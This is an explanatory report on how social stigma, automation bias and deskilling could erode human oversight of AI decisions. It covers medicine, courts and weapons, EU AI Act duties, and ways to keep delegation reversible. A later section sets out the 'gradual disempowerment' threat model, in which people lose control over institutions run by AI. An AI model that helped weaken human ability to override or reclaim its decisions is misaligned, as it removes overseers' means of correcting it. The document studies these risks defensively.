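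The judges may have overestimated this protection. In experiments, American adults were told about a judge who released a repeat drunk driver who then killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed the judge no less when an algorithm had recommended release, and they didn't clearly blame the judge more for rejecting its advice than for following it. Bernstein's mock jurors were much harsher on radiologists who overruled a correct AI, so the extra blame for overruling an AI probably varies by field. But overseers act on the blame they expect, and a new norm could change their expectations before it changed how juries or voters assign blame.

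Tennis provides unusually good data on how fear of public correction changes decisions. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) examines the Hawk-Eye camera system, which since 2006 has let players challenge an official's call and have it publicly overturned. Reversing a wrong "out" call is awkward, because the call has already stopped play and the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it. Once players could challenge calls, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it. The overall error rate within 100 mm of the line hardly changed, even though officials had shifted towards the mistake that was less awkward to reverse.

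Some social pressure currently discourages people from deferring to AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, a 2025 paper by Almog, suggests that workers may avoid using AI because they worry about how others see them, even when using it would make them more accurate. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) notes that openly relying on AI can make a worker seem less able or easier to replace. Some overseers therefore probably override AI too often, and a mild norm against careless overrides could improve their decisions. The norm would do harm if it grew strong enough to stop them from acting on serious doubts.

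### Automation bias

Overseers can also accept bad decisions because they don't notice that they're bad. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than a good system's would be.

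Studies that count harm across all cases report smaller numbers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong judgment in only 29. Time pressure seemed to make these mistakes more severe, though it did not make them more frequent. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting the AI's mistakes did harm in only 0.2% of observations. These rates depend on how often the AI is wrong, so a low rate doesn't show that overseers would catch its mistakes.

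In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the AI's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician resisted its advice in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign which answers seemed well supported. Still, an overseer is probably least likely to catch an AI's mistake when it comes with a convincing citation, and would also find it hardest to justify overriding the AI to colleagues in that case.

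Unlike an overseer with automation bias, who misses the mistake, a fearful one sees it and says nothing. Training might reduce the bias but would do little about the fear. Over time, fear could also make overseers less attentive. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research which found that people who trusted a self-driving system more were less likely to stay aware enough to take back control. Overseers who have learned to see intervening as reckless have even less reason to keep watching.

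### The moral crumple zone

The safety driver in the fatal Uber crash was an example of a moral crumple zone. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the term from the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error, and a journalist later said that without the operators' intervention "the plant would have saved itself". Yet managers had ignored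 a recurring fault in the filters for weeks, and the plant's designers had given the operators poor information. A norm against overriding would encourage people to blame operators for other accidents in the same way.

The Uber safety driver was blamed for not intervening, so at present operators can take the blame whether they override or not. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when their teammate was an AI rather than another human. This fits Elish's account but conflicts with the idea that people readily excuse an overseer for accepting an AI's wrong decision. A strong norm against overriding would give overseers an excuse for accepting such decisions.

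It is less clear who would take responsibility instead. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 274 participants supervised a drone through ten critical situations. Some could choose among six actions each time, while an AI narrowed the choice to four, two or one for others. The restrictions did not change how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI or its developer. A company might therefore be able to remove most of an overseer's control without attracting more blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly warns that keeping a "human-in-the-loop" shifts liability onto users and contractors.

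### When a person makes the AI's decisions worse

Overseers would deserve some of the stigma if they usually made decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They later built an automated system to do the same for generative AI. Its latest run, published as *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers. The figures below are differences measured in standard deviations, and a negative number means the combination did worse.

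| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever of the two was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average it would have been better to use only the stronger of the two. In the 2024 analysis, when people outperformed the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54.

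Two experiments with the same design illustrate the difference. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, overseers will become less useful as AI improves, at least for catching ordinary mistakes.

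The average loss is less certain than the table suggests. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022–23. The 2026 figure of −0.35 rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. But trials with doctors point the same way. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors with AI did not clearly do better than AI alone.

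In the 2026 analysis, people and AI also did better together when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task, though this could reflect other features of those studies. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI systems beat either alone because their different errors cancelled out. That advantage depends on people forming their own opinions. If a norm made doctors reluctant to disagree with the AI, their errors would become more like the AI's and the benefit would shrink.

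### What average accuracy leaves out

Most of these experiments are too small to include rare failures. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that some experiments estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images and others from as many as 500. A failure that happens once in 10,000 cases has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 500.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI makes an ordinary error in 2% of cases, each causing 1 unit of harm, and a severe error in 1 case in 10,000, each causing 1,000 units. Its expected harm per case is 0.02 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.12 units. Severe errors account for five-sixths of that harm, although they are only 1 in 201 of the AI's errors.

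A careful overseer catches half of both kinds of mistake but wrongly overrides 1% of the AI's correct decisions, at a cost of 1 each. A fearful overseer catches only 10% of the mistakes and wrongly overrides 0.1% of the correct decisions. Over 10,000 cases, we would expect:

| | Ordinary errors left | Wrong overrides | Severe failures left | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 200 | 0 | 1 | 0.120 |
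| Careful overseer | 100 | 98 | 0.5 | 0.070 |
| Fearful overseer | 180 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.109 |

The careful overseer removes about 42% of the expected cost and the fearful one about 9%. But a hospital that measured only accuracy would prefer the fearful overseer, whose decisions are right 98.09% of the time, compared with 98.02% for the careful one and 97.99% for the AI alone. It might use those figures to discipline the careful overseer, whose 98 wrong overrides would all be on record. The hospital would need about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one severe failure by the unsupervised AI.

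Other assumptions would reverse the result:

- If the careful overseer wrongly overrode more than 5% of correct decisions, the fearful one would do better. Above about 6.1%, having no overseer would be better than having the careful one.
- If a severe failure cost less than about 20 instead of 1,000, the fearful overseer would do better.
- If neither overseer could recognise severe failures, the careful one would cost 0.120 per case and the fearful one 0.119, so neither would be worth much.
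- If about 1 in 195 wrong overrides caused a severe failure of its own, the careful overseer would do no better than the AI alone.
- If fear stopped only doubtful overrides, so that the fearful overseer still caught half of the severe failures, the cost would be 0.069, slightly below the careful overseer's.

The last of these matters most for judging stigma. Colleagues would hardly condemn a pharmacist for stopping a dose 100 times too large, so people might still catch the most obvious errors despite a norm against overriding. The norm would do more damage where a severe failure looks like an ordinary recommendation, as the well-cited mistakes in Chanda and colleagues' study did.

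### The case against poor oversight

People who want less human oversight can reply that the careful overseer in this example is much better than most real ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. If doctors or drivers are equally bad at choosing when to intervene, their interventions will cause deaths, and a norm that discourages intervening could prevent some of those deaths. Himmelreich's proposal that decision makers commit in advance to defer would do so without shaming anyone.

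Oversight can also provide false assurance. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies ask of them. The policies then make faulty algorithms seem legitimate and let the agencies and vendors behind them avoid responsibility. In the example above, suppose a regulator, reassured by the promise of human review, approves an AI that fails severely twice as often as the original. With the fearful overseer, its expected cost would be about 0.20, higher than the 0.12 for the original AI with no overseer.

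Newer medical evidence mostly supports Green. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians explanations did not significantly protect them. The paper also cites work arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough unless the clinician has the knowledge, attention, authority and opportunity to intervene.

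Green's criticism is a strong argument against nominal oversight, but it doesn't support stigmatising intervention. Stigma would leave overseers in place but unwilling to intervene, so the public would still be assured that someone was overseeing the AI while losing much of the protection. Where people can't oversee an AI well, it would be more honest to remove the overseer and hold the AI to the standard for unsupervised systems.

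### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
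- stop it safely.

These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

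These duties do not yet apply, because amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for systems listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. That list includes AI for hiring and for some uses in courts. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the duties start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

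Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns what overseers are able to do. It does not require them to override anything, so a company could comply fully while its staff approved every recommendation. The article covers the risk that people may trust a machine too much, but not the risk that they may fear their colleagues' reaction if they reject its advice. Article 26 comes closer to addressing that fear because it requires overseers to have authority, but an employer can give someone the authority to override and still treat them badly for using it.

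### The talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty imposes an equivalent duty specifically for autonomous weapons. A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Jordan Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, also names Israel and reports that, after 13 years of discussion, countries agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028.

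Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. Jungherr and colleagues' survey of nine countries suggests that the public also favours human control. A moral norm in favour of human control of weapons may therefore exist without a law to enforce it. That norm could weaken before any treaty takes effect, particularly if armies come to believe that waiting for human approval gets their soldiers killed.

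### Can a legal duty survive a contrary moral norm?

Earlier laws without much moral support, such as the first drunk-driving laws and compulsory vaccination in Leicester, often stayed in force but lost much of their effect. A duty of human oversight would lose its effect even more easily, because nobody would have to break it openly. An official who approves 480 recommendations in an eight-hour day spends an average of one minute on each, but the signatures look the same as those of an official who checked.

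The most likely moral norm would condemn people who override an AI. Few people seem likely to condemn the rule that a person must be able to override it, so the norm would not directly contradict the law. Courts would not need to resolve a conflict between the right to override and colleagues' contempt for using it. The legal duty would probably remain in force for decades but lose most of its practical value much sooner.

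Legislators could make human oversight less likely to become a formality by requiring evidence that overseers intervene when they should. For instance, a regulator could have hospitals insert 100 known mistakes into an AI's recommendations each year, with safeguards to stop them from reaching patients. The careful overseer in the example would catch about 50 of them and the fearful one about 10. The test would show this difference within a year, while real severe failures might take decades to show it. But the planted mistakes would have to resemble severe failures, or the test would only measure how well staff catch ordinary mistakes.

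Legislators could also forbid employers from punishing people who override an AI in good faith after a documented check. This would reduce formal penalties, though colleagues could still think less of those who override. Green proposes moving the main safeguard from individuals to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval. Officials would then not have to defy an AI alone. However, the agency's staff and voters would be subject to the same moral norm, so this safeguard would work best if legislators adopted it before opinion turned against human control.

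## Gradual disempowerment and whether delegation can be reversed

A hospital whose doctors no longer dare to override its AI has a local problem, because patients can go elsewhere and regulators can intervene. If the same thing happened in companies, courts and ministries at about the same time, there might be nobody outside them able to correct it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known argument that this could happen even if no AI disobeys its instructions or seizes power.

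### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
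4. AI also follows existing incentives more effectively, including those that are bad for people.
5. Losses of influence in one system cause losses in the others.
6. People eventually can't command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle even to survive.

About 60% of US output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so companies mostly make what workers want to buy. If AI does the work, less money reaches households and companies have less reason to serve them. States similarly need people to pay taxes and staff the army, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can neglect its citizens without losing its income.

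People might try to use one system to repair another, for example by having the government tax AI and share out the proceeds. But they would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on them for tax revenue.

The claim that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them seems well supported. The outcome the paper describes is much more speculative, since a very rich society could keep everyone comfortable for a small share of its output. The paper gives reasons why a society might not do this, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

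### What stigma adds

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture covers moral norms. They treat beliefs, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. The spread of harmful beliefs has always been limited, because communities that adopted ruinous ones tended to fail, and the beliefs disappeared with them. If AI systems produce and pass on much of culture, a belief could keep spreading even though it harmed the people who held it. A norm against humans making decisions might spread this way, especially if companies that sell AI promoted it.

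The paper describes a state in which people come to see human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk", though it doesn't predict a moral norm against human control. As a remedy, it proposes cultural norms that support human agency. If the moral forecast is right, culture could instead produce norms that undermine it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who noticed gradual disempowerment would find it hard to coordinate to stop it, because the pressures on each system spread to the others. Stigma would make coordination even harder, because people who spoke up would face social penalties. In the simplified version of Kuran's model, someone with a private preference of 0.7 for restoring human control speaks up once they expect more than 30% of people to do the same. A social penalty worth 0.4 on the same scale would raise that threshold to 50%.

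*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions that see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will rationally remove it, and that the loss becomes irreversible once nobody can contest decisions. An institution that saw human judgment as dangerous would remove it even where it was cheap.

### Criticisms and replies

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper's argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, but he was far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. He also pointed out that an individual has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against them, but that societies rarely do. He expected AIs to check one another similarly.

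Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that the argument doesn't involve AIs uniting against anyone. Human preferences have shaped events because companies and governments needed human cooperation, even though nobody was in charge overall. Rival AIs could check one another forever without needing people. This reading of the paper seems right. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether owners would stay in control of their AIs, and Mowshowitz thinks competition would force them to give up that control.

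In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes things worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas new technologies have usually provoked conflict. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do as well as to what it does. Anticipation of very advanced AI could itself cause a sudden upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

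Events in 2026 fit Jedlička's view better than the idea that society wouldn't notice. Executives hurried to deny favouring a handover, and most people still distrust driverless cars. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those who resist will lose to those who don't, though this applies more to companies than to voters. If a stigma against human control spread before anyone had organised, it would weaken the opposition Jedlička expects. If it spread later, it could provoke a countermovement, as pressure to vaccinate did, and disempowerment would then be much less gradual.

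Others think some disempowerment is desirable. Supporters of a handover expect wise AI to use power better than people do. A more modest view is that people have always given up control to get something they valued more, as patients do when they trust a doctor. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, treats deference as a problem only when it leads to outcomes such as a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that aren't really the person's own.

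This is a good defence of delegating many decisions, but a much weaker defence of losing the ability to take them back. People would need that ability if they had delegated unwisely, and would lose little by keeping it otherwise.

### Lost skill

People can take back a decision they have delegated to AI only if someone still knows how to make it. The most discussed evidence on this is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres began using AI in late 2021 to help detect growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. They used it or not depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

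The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If introducing AI caused the whole difference, doctors working without it would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

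But the study was observational, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect what they find. The doctors may also have been busier, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382.

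The two groups of patients also differed, but some of the difference would have had the opposite effect, since the later group included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed, and doctors found eight cancers afterwards compared with six before, so it isn't clear that patients were seriously harmed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted polyps of at least 5 mm, so only the changes within each row below are comparable.

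| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group became significantly better or worse at working without AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this is because their doctors had stopped using it, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish doctors' loss may therefore be a temporary habit of looking less carefully. For experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the earlier odds, which makes a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate (0.69) unlikely. But there were only six experienced doctors, and among the inexperienced ones, an average of 17 more months of practice could have hidden some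 loss of skill.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Neither study can show what would happen after 20 years of using AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the decay of skills clinicians already had. Doctors who trained with AI from the start might never acquire those skills, and taking the AI away for a few months would not restore them.

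### Other obstacles to reversal

Reversing delegation requires skilled people, and they need colleagues and equipment. A hospital that had dismissed most of its radiologists could not quickly replace them, because an American radiologist trains for about nine years from the start of medical school. The shortage could begin before AI was good enough to do the work, because students and employers may stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment."

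Law could also make delegation harder to reverse. If courts made AI part of the standard of care, a hospital that went back to unaided doctors would risk a negligence claim each time a patient came to harm. It could defend itself with evidence that its doctors did just as well without AI, but it would struggle to collect that evidence without first letting them work unaided and risking such claims.

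Reversing delegation would also cost vendors sales and managers savings they had already budgeted for. Both groups would know exactly how much they had lost, but the people whom reversal protected from some future failure would not know who they were. Vendors would therefore probably lobby harder against reversal than those people would for it.

A moral norm against human control would affect how people interpreted the results of an attempt to restore it. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 2% of cases, practised doctors in 3%, and doctors who are out of practice in 5%. A hospital stops using the AI because it fears a rare but catastrophic fault. Over the first 10,000 cases, its doctors make 300 more mistakes than the AI would have. Once they are back in practice, the difference falls to 100 per 10,000 cases. Two-thirds of the early increase was temporary, but people who already thought human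 decisions were reckless would take the 300 extra mistakes as proof and might not wait for the doctors to improve.

### Celestial navigation

The US Navy has restored training in celestial navigation, the skill of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, after largely giving it up. The Naval Academy at Annapolis dropped its full course in the subject in 1998. The Navy ended training across the fleet in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). GPS could locate a ship to within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant might get within 1.5 miles. But GPS had no backup, and officers worried about cyberattacks. Training resumed for ships' navigators in 2011 and at Annapolis in 2015.

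The Academy had kept its sextants, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation and shared its materials. The Navy also has a chain of command, and Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, reports that the Chief of Naval Operations ordered the change. The Navy then added celestial navigation to its list of required competencies so that the change would last, according to Arneson. Learning the sextant didn't require anyone to give up GPS, and nobody seems to have thought it reckless.

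The return was slow and partial. Ocean Navigator reported that the new Annapolis lessons were three hours of theory and did not teach students to use a sextant, while officers at the Navy's school in Newport received 26 hours of classwork and practice. Waiting longer could have made the return harder. A foundation of veteran navigators that had kept the skill alive closed in 2002 because, its founder said, the old navigators had all died.

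### The 2020 exam grades

Britain took days to reverse its use of algorithms to set exam grades in 2020. When the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams that year, the English regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers what grade each student would most likely have achieved. It then used an algorithm to keep the overall results close to those of earlier years. On 13 August students learned that the algorithm had lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades and raised just over 2%, according to Research Professional News. Students protested. Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades* reports that Scotland had already abandoned its calculated grades on 11 August, and that Wales did so on 17 August, shortly before England.

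England could change course in four days because it already had a teacher's grade for every student. Under the UK government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, students also kept the algorithm's grade if it was higher, so nobody's grade fell. This made the reversal unusually popular, but the case is weaker evidence that people preferred human judgment, because the teachers were much more generous than the algorithm.

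Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told a House of Commons committee that the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept the system. In a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *A-Level row*, he wrote that it had failed to win confidence even where it worked as intended. Public opinion therefore favoured reversal. If people had thought teachers' grades were biased and reckless, ministers could still have fallen back on them but would have had much less reason to do so.

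The reversal forced universities to honour more offers and led the government to drop its planned limits on student numbers. In *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, the Office for Statistics Regulation expressed concern that fear of a backlash had made public bodies less willing to use statistical models at all.

### The repeal of Prohibition

Prohibition is the closest precedent for undoing a rule that rested on moral condemnation. The ban on alcohol took effect in January 1920 as part of the US Constitution, so repeal needed two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Repeal was complete by December 1933, although in 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped to write the ban, had said it was practically impossible.

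Millions of people kept drinking during Prohibition. Some breweries survived by making beer with almost no alcohol, so these breweries could supply real beer as soon as Congress allowed it in April 1933. The Depression also made governments want tax revenue from alcohol.

Opponents of the ban also made a moral case. The Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, which Pauline Sabin founded in 1929, argued that Prohibition encouraged crime and so endangered the families that temperance campaigners had claimed to protect. In 1932 a mail poll by the magazine *Literary Digest* drew more than four million replies, nearly three-quarters of them for repeal. The sample was unrepresentative, but the poll showed people who privately opposed the ban that many others did too. Congress then sent the question to specially elected state conventions, which bypassed legislatures where the temperance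 lobby was strong.

Prohibition shows that a moral norm can lose support even after it has entered a constitution. But drinkers had never stopped doing what the law forbade, whereas people who had delegated their decisions to AI would mostly have stopped making them. A change of opinion would therefore do much less to restore the earlier practice.

### Keeping reversal possible

Every measure that keeps delegation reversible costs money, which a competitor could save by skipping it. Mowshowitz doubts that requirements for human oversight could survive competition between companies and countries. Competitive pressure is less of a problem for courts, which have no competitors, or for hospitals that all answer to the same regulator.

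#### Practice without AI

The U.S. Navy now requires ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean crossings, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. It has also lengthened its course for navigators from five weeks to seven, and credits the change with a 17% increase in pass rates among enlisted sailors. An instructor says that students learn to notice when a computer display looks wrong. Overseers of AI need the same skill, though these claims about the course come from the Navy itself.

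The Polish study is less encouraging. Doctors there still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after AI became available, yet their detection rate seems to have fallen. Practice without AI may not help much if the problem is a habit of relying on it.

Practicing without AI can also harm patients. A navigator can practice with a sextant while the GPS stays on, but a patient whose doctor practices without AI loses its help. Budzyń and colleagues cite trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If a hospital did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, doctors would miss adenomas in about 8 more patients per 1,000. Anyone who thought it wrong to decide without AI would probably also condemn doing so for practice.

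A safer method is to have doctors commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. This is an example of the "cognitive forcing" that Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying. It takes more time, but every patient still gets the AI's help.

#### Staffed fallback systems

*Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats* (Lin, 2015) discusses the Navy's return to the sextant as a defence against attacks on electronic systems. The exam reversal is better evidence that a fallback works, because England used one. That fallback required teachers to spend time on grades that the algorithm then changed.

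A human fallback can be enough even if it covers only part of the AI's work. Suppose a hospital had 40 radiologists before AI and needs 10 with it. Keeping another 10 in reserve would double what it spends on radiologists, but if the AI failed, the 20 could read half of the scans. That would be enough if no more than half were urgent. The reserve radiologists would also need practice to keep their skills.

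#### Expiry dates on delegated authority

A law could let an AI make a class of decisions for five years, after which people would take them back unless legislators renewed the arrangement. Expiry dates have a mixed record. The US Congress let its 1994 ban on assault weapons lapse on schedule in 2004. But in 2006 it made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers that the 2001 Patriot Act had set to expire.

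Expiry dates make companies less willing to invest, and useful systems could lapse because legislators were busy or deadlocked. Expiry dates also achieve little if nobody can do the work without the AI when the date arrives, since legislators would then have to renew. A short trial without the AI before each renewal would show whether legislators could still choose not to renew.

#### Published override results

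Hospitals and agencies could publish how often people overrode an AI and what happened next. This would reveal good overrides that otherwise go unnoticed. In Bernstein's study, mock jurors were also more lenient towards radiologists when they knew how often the AI was wrong. But nobody seems to have tested whether publishing such results makes delegation easier to reverse.

Publishing the results would take staff time and reduce patients' privacy somewhat, and the figures could increase the stigma. The careful overseer in the earlier example made 98 wrong overrides in 10,000 cases, far more than the fearful one, but prevented more harm. Published results should therefore include the AI mistakes that people accepted, and how much harm each kind of mistake did. Even then, people may avoid risky cases to protect their record. After New York began publishing death rates among heart surgeons'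 patients in the early 1990s, recorded mortality fell, but some surgeons said they had turned away very sick patients.

#### Protection for dissent

Conscience clauses and bans on punishing good-faith overrides don't protect anyone from colleagues' disapproval. Confidentiality may protect people better. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers about safety problems, including their own mistakes. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported to NASA within ten days. The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, so people evidently trust it, though its effect on accidents is hard to separate from everything else that has made flying safer. Its main drawback is that some careless people escape punishment.

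A similar system for AI could reveal that many overseers share the same doubts before any of them has to voice them publicly. It would be less help to a surgeon who has to override an AI in front of colleagues.
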